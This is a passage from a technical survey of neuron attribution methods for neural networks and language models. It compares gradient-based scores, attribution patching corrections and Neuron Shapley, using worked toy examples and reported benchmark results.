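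This failure does not depend on how many layers separate A and B. If we inserted more layers between them that passed the value a along unchanged, each would multiply the derivatives by 1, and every score in the table would stay the same, as long as we did not also score the copies.

A separate fault arises when a method treats one hidden layer as the network's input, as internal influence does, and as Integrated Gradients does when applied directly to a hidden layer. Such a method does not measure the effect of removing neurons from two layers together. Exact Shapley values have the same fault if the players come from only one layer at a time. In the backup network, A and B would each be the only player in their game, and both would score 0. If Ghorbani and Zou had this practice in mind, their criticism was reasonable, but the fault comes from the choice of players, not the use of gradients.

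### Layers that compensate for one another

Language models contain backups of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another layer compensates. This happened even in models trained without any form of dropout, so the compensation does not depend on training a network to cope with missing parts. In the same experiments, ablating a layer usually affected only a small number of later layers.

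Compensation, also known as self-repair, makes the leave-one-out effect a doubtful standard for judging gradients. Kramár and colleagues use activation patching as the ground truth, but acknowledge that it gives less weight to a component when later ones compensate for its loss. One alternative is the direct effect, the part of a component's influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. It is easy to compute for every neuron at once, but it is zero for any neuron that affects the output only through later components, including every neuron at a token before the last one.

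In the backup network, the direct effects are 1 for A and 0 for B, which match the gradient × activation values. Gradients can therefore identify a neuron that looks useless under ablation, provided that the backup is inactive when the network runs normally. They can also identify substitutes that are all active at once. For example, Shilov and colleagues used gradient × activation to find six vowel neurons, each in a different layer.

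### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for neurons and parts of attention layers that matter under activation patching but get low scores from attribution patching. They found two common causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which determines how much information a token takes from itself and earlier tokens. The head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can draw on, which gives each of these tokens a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of these tokens' value vectors.

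When one key's attention score is far above the rest, its attention weight is almost 1 and hardly changes when the score changes slightly. If only this key's score changes, the weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the score exceeds the combined level of the others by 5 on the first prompt and falls short by 5 on the second. The weight drops from 0.993 to 0.007. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0066, so a linear estimate gives a drop of 0.066 instead of 0.987. Any earlier neuron that acts through this key therefore also gets too low an attribution score.

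To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the changed query or key, then multiply the actual change in the attention weights by the metric's gradient with respect to those weights. They still treat the rest of the network as linear. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In the language model Pythia-12B, this method ranked far fewer important queries and keys too low than attribution patching did.

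The second cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, giving −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. Suppose the model has ten layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.0025. The final score is 1.02/9, or about 0.11, which is more than twice the true effect of 0.05 but large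 enough for a researcher to test the neuron.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed on a prompt about cities and countries. To check whether cancellation had caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three worst cases. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The first two ratios fit cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

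For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs, which together make up the method AtP*. For neurons scored over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt and averaging makes it less of a problem.

They also offer a way to check for missed neurons. After setting aside the neurons with the highest scores, they patch random subsets of the rest and use the results to estimate an upper limit on the effect of any single neuron. The method assumes that the effects of neurons in a group roughly add up, so interactions bias its estimates. Suppose we ablate each neuron in the backup network with probability p. The output falls by 1 only if both are ablated, so subsets that include A lower it by p on average and subsets without A leave it unchanged. The estimated effect of ablating A is therefore −p, although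 ablating it alone has no effect. This bias is useful for finding backups because it reveals a neuron that matters only in combination.

### Self-repair inside one attention head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) lists three sources of self-repair that earlier researchers identified in language models. Some attention heads act as backups for others. Some MLP neurons normally erase part of an earlier component's output, so they erase less when that component is removed. Layer normalization, which rescales the combined output of earlier components to a standard size, amplifies the remaining contributions when one is removed.

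They add a fourth source, the softmax. Suppose a head gives weights of ½, ½ and almost 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first token's score shifts its weight to the second, and the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. The four results match those of the backup network, but here the substitutes are in the same attention head. Interactions can therefore make a gradient score fail even within a single head.

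Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient vanishes in such cases. Let sⱼ be the weight on token j and gⱼ the metric's slope with respect to that weight. The metric's slope with respect to the token's score before the softmax is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

with the sum running over the other tokens. If token k carries the same information as token j, then gⱼ − gₖ is zero. If token k carries different information but has almost no weight, sₖ is close to zero. Either way, the term contributes almost nothing, and the slope is close to zero even for a token that supplies half of the output.

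Their method, GIM, changes the backward run in three ways. First, it flattens the softmax weights before computing their derivatives. If the weights in the example become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the slope for the first token's score becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 instead of zero. Flattening is meant to approximate the effect of changing several scores together. Edin and colleagues chose it because it worked well in tests, not because they could derive it from a definition of joint removal.

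The second change treats the scale factor in layer normalization as a constant, which removes the amplification from the gradient. The third change applies to products. Suppose x = 3 feeds both a query, 4x = 12, and a key, 5x = 15, and the attention score is their product, 180. The derivative with respect to x is 120, so x times the derivative is 360, twice the true effect of removing x. GIM halves the gradient at each multiplication, which gives the correct value of 180.

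Kramár and colleagues' fix for attention recomputes the softmax after changing only one attention score. In the head with two substitutes, changing either score alone does not change the output, so the fix would give each an attribution of zero. This is a more accurate estimate than GIM's of the effect of removing one score alone. GIM deliberately gives both scores a positive attribution because it tries to estimate the effect of removing substitutes together.

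### Correcting individual effects with the Hessian

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take individual removal as their target and correct attribution patching with second derivatives. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the part of the Hessian for that component, their estimate is

δ · ∂F/∂y + ½ · δᵀHδ

The second term measures how the slope changes as the component's activation changes. For a single neuron, it is ½δ² times the second derivative. In the attention example from Edin and colleagues, the score is 20x². Changing x from 3 to 0 gives a first-order estimate of −360 and a correction of +180. Their sum, −180, is the exact change in the score.

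Software can calculate this correction without building the full Hessian. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ to get a single number, and differentiates that number with a second backward pass, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Including the forward pass, this takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the rest of the network, not from the activation function of the component being patched. They found that the second derivative of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with the activation function's second derivative produced errors above 750%.

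Their results for individual neurons fit this argument less well. The table gives median errors, in percent, for estimates made just before and just after a neuron's activation function.

| Model and point of measurement | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, before | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M, after | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, before | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B, after | 6.2 | 6.1 |

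The later layers are the same in both cases. Moving the measurement past the activation function removes most of the error, which suggests that the function itself caused much of it. Zhang and Wang's comparison may miss this because, as written, it leaves out a factor. If z is the input to the activation function f, and y = f(z), then the chain rule gives

d²F/dz² = F″(y) · f′(z)² + F′(y) · f″(z)

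The local term is f″(z) multiplied by F′(y), the metric's slope with respect to the neuron's output. Zhang and Wang compare the left side with f″(z) alone, so a low correlation is unsurprising when F′(y) varies from neuron to neuron.

Most neuron attribution methods score a neuron after its activation function, so the low errors there are encouraging. At that point, a plain gradient typically predicts the effect of replacing the neuron's activation to within about 4% to 6%.

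The correction makes a bigger difference for attention heads. In one common test, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a second prompt swaps the names. One of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest effect. Its true effect is 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

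In various tests, Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tried splitting the change in activation into five steps and correcting each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 54.71 |
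| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | 30.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 77.68 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 34.07 |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M because the change in activation was too large for a quadratic approximation. Using five steps solved that problem but left an error of 18%. Integrating the gradient separately for each head should recover the true effect exactly if the steps are small enough. Yet the error on this task was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35, so large steps probably do not explain the remaining error.

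GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM aims instead to find sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour, and Edin and colleagues report that it does this better than the other methods on a standard benchmark. This test can't show whether GIM divides credit badly, because a method that gives credit to substitutes should disagree with individual ablation. The choice of error measure also matters. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

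### What the correction leaves out

In the backup network, ablating A leaves the output at 1, but the first-order estimate is a drop of 1. The one-step correction doesn't change this estimate because the second derivative at a = 1 is zero. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate, to warn users about untrustworthy estimates. Here the score is zero, the best possible value, although the estimate is completely wrong.

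Their theory assumes a smooth metric, but B's activation function has a sharp bend. Suppose B instead applies GELU, a smooth function used in many language models, to 1 − 2a. Ablating A still leaves the output unchanged. The first-order estimate is −1.17 and the corrected one is −0.68, so the correction removes less than half of the error. The reliability score is 0.41, above Zhang and Wang's suggested threshold of 0.3. At that threshold on Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large.

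Taking more steps gives a better estimate of A's individual effect. With the original B, five steps give −0.2, and the estimate approaches zero as the steps get smaller. But then A and B both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out. The scores in this network therefore become less informative as the estimate improves, because the only remaining sign of A's importance was the estimation error.

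Finding the backup requires terms that involve both neurons. Zhang and Wang leave these cross terms out of their correction because they do not change individual effects. They estimate that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure every pair grows with the square of the number of components. Single neurons would need fewer, because differentiating one neuron's slope gives its second derivatives with all the others at once, but this still takes one backward run per neuron.

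There is a cheaper option if we want only each neuron's share of the interactions. For neurons in one layer, we can set δ to the changes in all their activations together and compute Hδ once. The score for the change caused by ablation is then

δᵢ · ∂F/∂yᵢ + ½ · δᵢ · (Hδ)ᵢ

This splits every cross term equally between the two neurons involved. In the product example, each neuron gets −6 + 3 = −3, and the two scores add up to the true change of −6. If the metric is exactly quadratic, these scores are the Shapley values with their signs reversed. Zhang and Wang's appendix describes computing the correction for all components at once and extracting each component's part from the result. This calculation includes the cross terms, so it does not match the formula for individual effects in the main text.

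Second derivatives can therefore capture some interactions with little compute, but only those that appear near the actual activations. In the backup network, B's activation is already zero, so ablating B doesn't change that value, and its cross term with A is also zero.

Better estimates of individual effects can still help researchers choose groups. The five-step correction beat standard attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of six settings on a benchmark that tests whether selected connections reproduce a model's behaviour, scoring better on both of its measures.

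### Switching off many neurons at once

Interactions between layers matter most when someone removes a large share of a network. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) switch off the neurons with the lowest scores for each input to save memory and time. They also switch off whole attention heads. The scores come from a single backward pass, so they describe the intact model. Once some neurons in one layer are off, neurons in later layers receive different inputs, so their activations and gradients change, and a neuron that had a low score may now be needed.

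Recomputing the scores after each layer would deal with this, much as Tanaka and colleagues recompute theirs during pruning, but it needs several more runs of the model. Song and colleagues instead add a correction to gradient × activation:

xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + ½ · |xᵢ| · √(Σₖ (∂F/∂xₖ)²)

where xᵢ is the neuron's activation and the sum covers all neurons in its layer. The square root comes from an upper bound on the error that switching off neuron i can cause in the choice of neurons in a later layer. The factor of ½ comes from measurements on one model, Phi-2, where the typical error was about half of the bound.

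The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction adds a fixed multiple of the size of the neuron's activation. It contains no term for any pair of neurons and no information about which later neurons depend on neuron i. In a layer of 10,240 neurons with equal slopes, the correction would be about 50 times as large as gradient × activation, and the ranking would be almost the same as a ranking by activation size.

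The derivation also makes two doubtful assumptions. First, it assumes that gradient × activation has the same total in every layer, which is true of ReLU networks without biases but not in general. If one layer has activation x = 1 and the next computes x², the first neuron scores 2 and the second scores 1. The models in the experiments use other activation functions, and several multiply activations together. Second, the proof assumes that switching off a neuron does not change the gradients in its own layer, although the paper starts from the premise that removing a neuron changes other neurons' scores.

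Even so, the correction worked much better than the original score. The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with reference answers, when 30% of neurons stay active. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely an answer's wording matches the reference.

| Model | All neurons active | Activation size | Gradient × activation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
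| Llama-3-8B | 26.52 | 6.89 | 2.53 | 11.84 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.72 | 2.75 | 0.31 | 5.29 |
| MobiLlama-0.5B | 5.45 | 1.73 | 1.19 | 4.07 |

Song and colleagues claim that switching off up to 70% of neurons lowers accuracy by less than 5%, but Gemma-2B loses about half of its score at 70%.

Gradient × activation does worse than activation size in all four models, even though it is usually the better predictor of what happens when a single neuron is removed. It ranks neurons by signed score, so it first removes those with the most negative scores, which seem to lower the probability of the next token. If individual effects added up, removing these neurons would raise that probability. Instead, removing many low-scoring neurons ruins the answers. Ranking by the absolute value of gradient × activation isn't enough to fix this, as it gave 18.5 for Phi-2 and 4.17 for Llama-3-8B.

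Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to dependence between layers. The correction helped Phi-2 least in relative terms, and they note that Phi-2 runs the attention and MLP parts of each block in parallel, which reduces that dependence. Gemma and MobiLlama run them in sequence. But these models also differ in size, training and activation function. The published results do not include a more direct test, which would compare the corrected scores with scores recomputed after each layer.

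## Metrics that cannot be differentiated

Gradient scores need a metric with a derivative. Leino and colleagues' method requires the quantity it explains to be continuous and differentiable. Ghorbani and Zou's method needs only a number for each ablated network, which can be its accuracy, its loss or the gap in its performance between groups of people.

### Why accuracy has no useful gradient

A classifier gets an item right if its margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class, is above zero. A small change in an activation shifts the margin slightly, but accuracy changes only if some item's margin crosses zero. The derivative of accuracy with respect to any activation is therefore zero, except at the rare activation values where some item's margin is exactly zero. Accuracy jumps at those values, so it has no derivative there.

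Exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its text is identical to a reference, has the same problem. If a model always picks the most probable next token, a small change in an activation alters the probabilities but almost never the text, so the score almost never changes. The same is true when the text is a program scored by running tests, because an unchanged program passes or fails the same tests.

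Suppose we score the two-neuron network from the first section as correct (1) when its output exceeds 2.5 and incorrect (0) otherwise. At x = 1 the output is 4, so the metric is 1. Ablating A or B reduces the output to 1 or 2, and the metric to 0. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore 1, and both Shapley values are ½. Gradient × activation and conductance both give each neuron 0, because the metric's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The conductances sum to 0 although the metric rises from 0 to 1 along the integration path, which violates completeness.

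Replacing the jump with a steep ramp fixes conductance. If the metric rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the output goes from 2.45 to 2.55, the conductances are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. But the ramp covers only 2% of the path, so computing the conductances accurately takes hundreds of steps. Gradient × activation is still zero, because the metric is flat at the actual input.

Ablation doesn't need a gradient because it compares the metric's values before and after a large change to the network. Removing a single filter can still have too small an effect to change the metric. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing 20 random filters from Inception-v3 left its accuracy the same, so for most filters the leave-one-out effect on accuracy is probably zero or close to it. The Shapley value gets more information from the metric because it also tests each filter in networks that are already missing other filters,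 where more examples are close to the decision boundary.

### Hard choices inside the model

The network itself can also contain jumps. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router gives each of several subnetworks, or experts, a score for the current token and sends the token only to the k experts with the highest scores. Suppose there are two experts and k = 1. The first expert's score is a neuron's activation, 1.2, and the second's is always 1. The first expert outputs 5 and the second outputs 2. A small change in the activation leaves the output at 5, so the derivative is zero. But ablating the neuron sends the token to the second expert and reduces the output to 2.

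The metric here is the output itself, which is already smooth, so choosing a different metric would not help. Many routers also multiply an expert's output by a weight based on its score. This gives the neuron a nonzero derivative, but that derivative still omits the effect of switching experts. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with another discrete choice, in a model that learns where to divide text into tokens.

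Attribution methods that search for the best set of neurons to keep can also introduce a step that cannot be differentiated, because each neuron is either kept or replaced. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) avoids this by giving every component a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to the number of components to keep. A component with weight 0.3 outputs a mixture of 30% of its own value and 70% of its value on a second prompt. The weights have useful derivatives, so ordinary training can adjust them. The final test still keeps or replaces each component entirely.

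### How the surrogate changes the ranking

To use gradients when accuracy is the goal, researchers usually replace accuracy with a differentiable surrogate metric. The result can depend heavily on which surrogate they choose.

For example, a test might have 100 items with two possible answers each. Neuron A adds 5 to the margin of 90 items, bringing it to 10. Neuron B adds 0.4 to the margin of the other 10 items, bringing it to 0.2. With the mean margin as the surrogate, gradient × activation gives A a score of 4.5 and B a score of 0.04. But ablating A lowers its items' margins to 5, so the network still gets them right and accuracy doesn't change. Ablating B lowers its items' margins to −0.2, so the network gets them wrong and accuracy falls by 10 percentage points.

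Log-loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, ranks neurons A and B correctly. For a margin m it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and it falls at the rate 1/(1 + eᵐ) as the margin increases. This rate is 0.00005 at a margin of 10 and 0.45 at 0.2, so A's score is about 0.0002 and B's is 0.018. A's score greatly underestimates even its effect on log-loss, since ablating A would raise the mean loss by 0.006. B's effect is still larger, at 0.02.

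Log-loss is a poor surrogate for accuracy on items that the network gets wrong by a wide margin. Suppose the test has ten more items with a margin of −4, and neuron C adds 3 to each margin. Ablating C does not reduce accuracy because the network already gets these items wrong. The table gives gradient × activation for each surrogate, summed over the 110 items. For log-loss, it shows the estimated reduction in the loss.

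| Neuron | Correct answers lost on ablation | Margin | Log-loss | Probability of the correct answer | Half the squared probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 450 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 29.5 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Log-loss ranks C far above B because its slope is steepest where the network is most wrong. The probability of the correct answer levels off at both ends, so it gives the most credit for items near the boundary, which are most likely to change.

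Even this surrogate can miss an essential neuron. If a neuron adds 12 to a margin that ends at 10, ablating it lowers the margin to −2 and makes the answer wrong. But the probability is almost flat at a margin of 10, so the neuron's score is only 0.0005 per item. This is the saturation problem again, and integrating along a path helps. The probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.12 over that drop in margin, so an integrated score would be 0.88.

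### Surrogates in language models

Yamamoto and colleagues chose their culture neurons using the probability p of the correct answer as the metric. For each question, they took each neuron's highest gradient × activation over the prompt tokens and weighted it by p, reasoning that confident correct answers are more informative. This is equivalent to using p²/2 as the surrogate, because the derivative of p²/2 is p times the derivative of p. In the table, the weighting reduces C's score from 0.53 to 0.01.

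They then measured accuracy. They had chosen the neurons using questions on food, work and sport, and they tested the model on questions about education, family and holidays. In the language model Gemma-3-12B, masking 8,087 selected neurons lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Masking the same number of random neurons left accuracy at an average of 63.6% over ten draws. Masking neurons selected with two activation-based methods had a negligible effect.

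The selection was more specific in some models than in others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, masking the selected neurons also lowered accuracy on a common-sense test from 76.7% to 52.0%, while masking random neurons lowered it to 72.8%. Even so, the experiment shows that the gradient of a surrogate can find neurons that accuracy depends on, though showing that these neurons matter most would require ranking neurons by their effect on accuracy itself.

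*Matryoshka Attribution* shows that a method can do well on a surrogate metric but less well on accuracy. The paper uses a benchmark that keeps only a model's top-ranked components and measures how much of the original gap between the raw scores of the correct and incorrect answers remains. This gap has no upper limit, so an excess when keeping one number of components can offset a shortfall when keeping another. The paper therefore adds a measure of how often the correct answer still has the higher score. Two earlier methods that learn which components to keep, each trained for a single number of components, did well on the gap but worse than a plain gradient score on the new measure.

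The new measure also gives more weight to small groups, which may explain part of the reversal. The gap has the advantage of capturing partial effects that are too small to change the answer.

### Differentiating an expected reward

A surrogate isn't necessary if the model's output is random, as it usually is for language models, which draw each token according to its probability. A single answer passes or fails, but the chance of passing changes smoothly with the activations, so it can be differentiated.

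Let g be a factor that multiplies a neuron's activation at every token, so that g = 1 is the intact network. Let p(s) be the probability that the model produces the answer s, and R(s) the reward for it, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is the sum of p(s) · R(s) over all possible answers. Only p(s) depends on g, so

d/dg E[R] = Σ R(s) · dp(s)/dg

= Σ p(s) · R(s) · d log p(s)/dg = E[R · d log p/dg]

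The second line follows because the derivative of log p is p's derivative divided by p. At g = 1, the result is the neuron's gradient × activation, summed over tokens, with expected reward as the metric.

To estimate the derivative of the expected reward, we sample some answers, score them with the reward function R, multiply each reward by the derivative of that answer's log-probability, and average the products. This calculation doesn't require the derivative of R. The estimate is also unbiased, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists three names for this method: the score function estimator, the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how researchers use it to train language models with rewards that can come from a unit test or a program that checks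 mathematical answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the expected reward is the probability of the correct answer. Before weighting, the surrogate that Yamamoto and colleagues differentiate is therefore the expected accuracy of a model that samples its answers, and it can be computed without sampling. The estimator is useful when there are too many correct answers to list, as with programs that pass a test. It does not handle discrete choices inside the model unless the model also makes those choices at random.

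The disadvantage is that the estimates are noisy. For one of neuron B's items, the correct answer has a probability of 0.55, and the expected reward rises by 0.25 per unit of margin. A single sampled answer gives an estimate of this slope of 0.45 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Subtracting a constant from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average estimate, because the derivative of log p averages to zero. If we subtract the average reward, 0.55, the estimates become 0.20 for a correct answer and 0.30 for a wrong one, and the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

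Subtracting a baseline hardly helps when success is rare. If one answer in a thousand passes, the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 32 times the quantity being estimated, and reducing the typical error to 10% takes around 100,000 answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that when answers are long, a single reward at the end also does not show which tokens were responsible. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) cites a model that used the estimator to learn sentence structure and produced trees about as inconsistent as random ones. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* found the basic version too noisy with one sample per text and had to add further noise reduction.

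### Expected reward as a basis for neuron scores

In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the estimator to score neurons, which they believe is a first for language models. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, assigns a reward to each whole chain of reasoning, for example based on whether its final answer is correct. Like Integrated Gradients, it averages the derivatives along a straight line from zero activations to the actual ones.

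In a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6% on school-level problems and from 63.0% to 65.8% on harder ones. Li and colleagues also checked whether each method's top neurons, about 5% of the total, matched those they found by ablating groups of neurons.

| Method | Overlap with neurons found by ablation |
|---|---|
| Integrated Policy Gradient | 30.5% |
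| Integrated Gradients | 9.1% |
| Neuron Shapley | 7.2% |
| Random choice | 6.4% |

A gradient method can use correctness as its reward and still agree with ablation better than the methods it was compared with, although it missed most of the neurons in the reference set. Neuron Shapley's overlap with ablation is surprisingly low, since an accurate Shapley value for correctness should overlap much more than a random choice does. This baseline may have used too few samples or a different metric.

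As written, the path integral in this method samples answers from the intact model and reuses them at every point of the path, but the true expected reward at each point depends on the answers that the altered model would give. Suppose a single neuron supplies a margin of 4 on a question with two one-token answers. Removing it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.98 to 0.5. If we reuse the intact model's answers and subtract its average reward, the estimated slope is 0.018 at every point of the path. The score is then 4 × 0.018 = 0.07, the same as gradient × activation, instead of the actual drop of 0.48. In this example the integration does not correct for saturation, though it could still help with longer answers.

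Li and colleagues also have the model always choose the most probable token in their main tests. Expected reward under sampling is then only a proxy for accuracy, because a neuron can make a correct answer more likely without changing which answer is most probable.

Arora and colleagues use the same kind of estimator differently, to train attribution scores directly on a reward that has no gradient. In that experiment, though, the scores are for groups of weights rather than activations.

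Expected rewards can also be estimated without any derivatives. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) scores a step in a model's reasoning by how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer, which it estimates by letting the model finish the text many times. The same method could score a neuron by comparing success rates with and without it. But detecting a fall from 70% to 68% with a standard error of one point would take about 4,300 answers in each condition, and every neuron would need its own set of ablated answers. The score function estimator uses one set of answers for all neurons, which is the main reason to accept its noise.

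### From single predictions to a whole test set

Ghorbani and Zou also object that gradient methods mostly explain single predictions. The basic reply, given in the first section, is that the scores can be averaged over inputs, as internal influence does by definition.

Leino and colleagues tested whether such averages lose much information. In the image classifier VGG16, they switched off the units of one layer in order of influence and recorded how quickly the score for the predicted class fell. Ranking the units by their average influence over a class worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each image. For pixels, scored with Integrated Gradients, the gap between the two rankings was larger. This makes sense because an object can appear anywhere in a picture, while a unit in a late layer can respond to it wherever it appears. Averaging scores for single predictions into a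 global score therefore works better for neurons than for pixels.

Attribution scores for individual items can be averaged to get a score for accuracy, because accuracy is an average over items. Shapley values can be averaged in the same way because they are additive. For a signed difference between two groups' accuracies, the item scores can be added up with weights. Other common metrics are not sums over items, so item scores, including Shapley values, cannot be added up for them.

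One example is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another, and ablating a neuron lowers these figures to 70% and 78%. Worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a drop of 10 points. The neuron's effects on the two groups are 20 and 2 points, and no fixed weighting of such effects gives the correct drop for every neuron. A gradient would reflect only the group that is worst before the ablation, so it would not capture the other group becoming the worst.

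Another such metric is F1, which combines the share of real cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It equals 2T/(2T + F + M), where T is the number of cases found, F the number of false alarms and M the number of cases missed. The value of getting one item right therefore depends on the results for all the others. Finding one more of the missed cases raises F1 by 0.009 when T = 50, F = 10 and M = 40, but by 0.018 when T = 5, F = 10 and M = 85.

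Neuron Shapley can use either metric by evaluating each ablated network on the whole test set. But the hospitals in Ghorbani and Zou's example could not add up their separate neuron scores to get a score for F1 over all patients. Gradients can also handle F1 if a surrogate replaces the counts with sums of probabilities. The chain rule then weights each item's derivative by a factor that depends on the totals, so the calculation needs one pass over the test set to find the totals before it can score the neurons.

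### When the outputs are random

Expected reward has a derivative when outputs are random, but the randomness complicates the Shapley value, which requires each set of neurons to have one fixed value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines this problem for parts of a language model's prompt, and its argument also applies to neurons.

Suppose a model always answers correctly with neurons A and B both working, never with neither or with B alone, and half the time with A alone. The Shapley formula uses v(A) twice, with a plus sign in A's score and a minus sign in B's:

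φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(B)]

φ(B) = ½[v(B) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(A)]

If we rerun the model each time v(A) appears, v(A) may be 1 in the first line and 0 in the second. The scores are then 1 and ½, which sum to 1.5 although the total to share is 1. If the two values are swapped, the scores are ½ and 0. Completeness fails because the two values of v(A) no longer cancel.

Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by running the model once for each set and storing the result. In the example, the scores are then either 1 and 0 or ½ and ½, depending on the stored value of v(A). Both pairs sum to 1, but neither matches the scores for the expected metric, ¾ and ¼. They warn that storing one result can make the model look less random than it is. They add that averaging several fresh runs reduces the noise but doesn't restore completeness. We can combine the two methods by averaging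 many runs for each set and using that same average wherever the set appears. The scores then sum to the estimated total and approach ¾ and ¼ as the number of runs grows.

The conditions on null and symmetric players hold only in a weak sense. Naudot and colleagues prove that a player scores zero if adding it never changes the observed result. But a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can still appear to change the result, because the runs with and without it use separate random draws. Storing the result for each set of neurons doesn't prevent this, because the sets with and without the neuron are different. Using the same random numbers for every set does prevent it, because the model then produces identical answers with and without the neuron.

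Ghorbani and Zou's basic sampling method avoids the problem with completeness. It removes neurons one at a time in a random order and scores each by the resulting change in the metric. The value measured after removing one neuron is also the starting value for the next, so the intermediate values cancel and the changes sum to the total change for that run, even if the metric is random. Their faster version loses this property because it stops updating some neurons' scores before others.

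## Neuron Shapley against conductance in experiments

Ghorbani and Zou support their criticism of gradient scores with experiments on two image classifiers. They rank the filters by Neuron Shapley and by conductance, remove the filters at the top of each list, and compare the results. Neuron Shapley performs better in every comparison, and they report that it needs about as much computation as conductance. However, the tests favour Neuron Shapley in several ways, and conductance needed that much computation only because they calculated it in a needlessly slow way.

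### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Computing the exact Shapley value of one of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters would require measuring the network's accuracy with every possible subset of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou use the sampling method from the previous section. Starting from the intact network, they remove filters one at a time in a random order and credit each with the resulting drop in accuracy. Averaging a filter's credit over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

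The first of two shortcuts that reduce the work is early truncation. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops removing filters and gives all the remaining ones zero for that order. The threshold for the face classifier is 60%, roughly what it would score by always naming the more common class. For Inception-v3, it is 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. Since removing about a tenth of Inception's filters at random ruins its accuracy, truncation skips more than 90% of the removals in each order. But the scores no longer add up to the full total. With a threshold of 20%, the scores from each order add up only to the fall from 74% to just below 20%, which leaves up to 20 of the 74 points unassigned.

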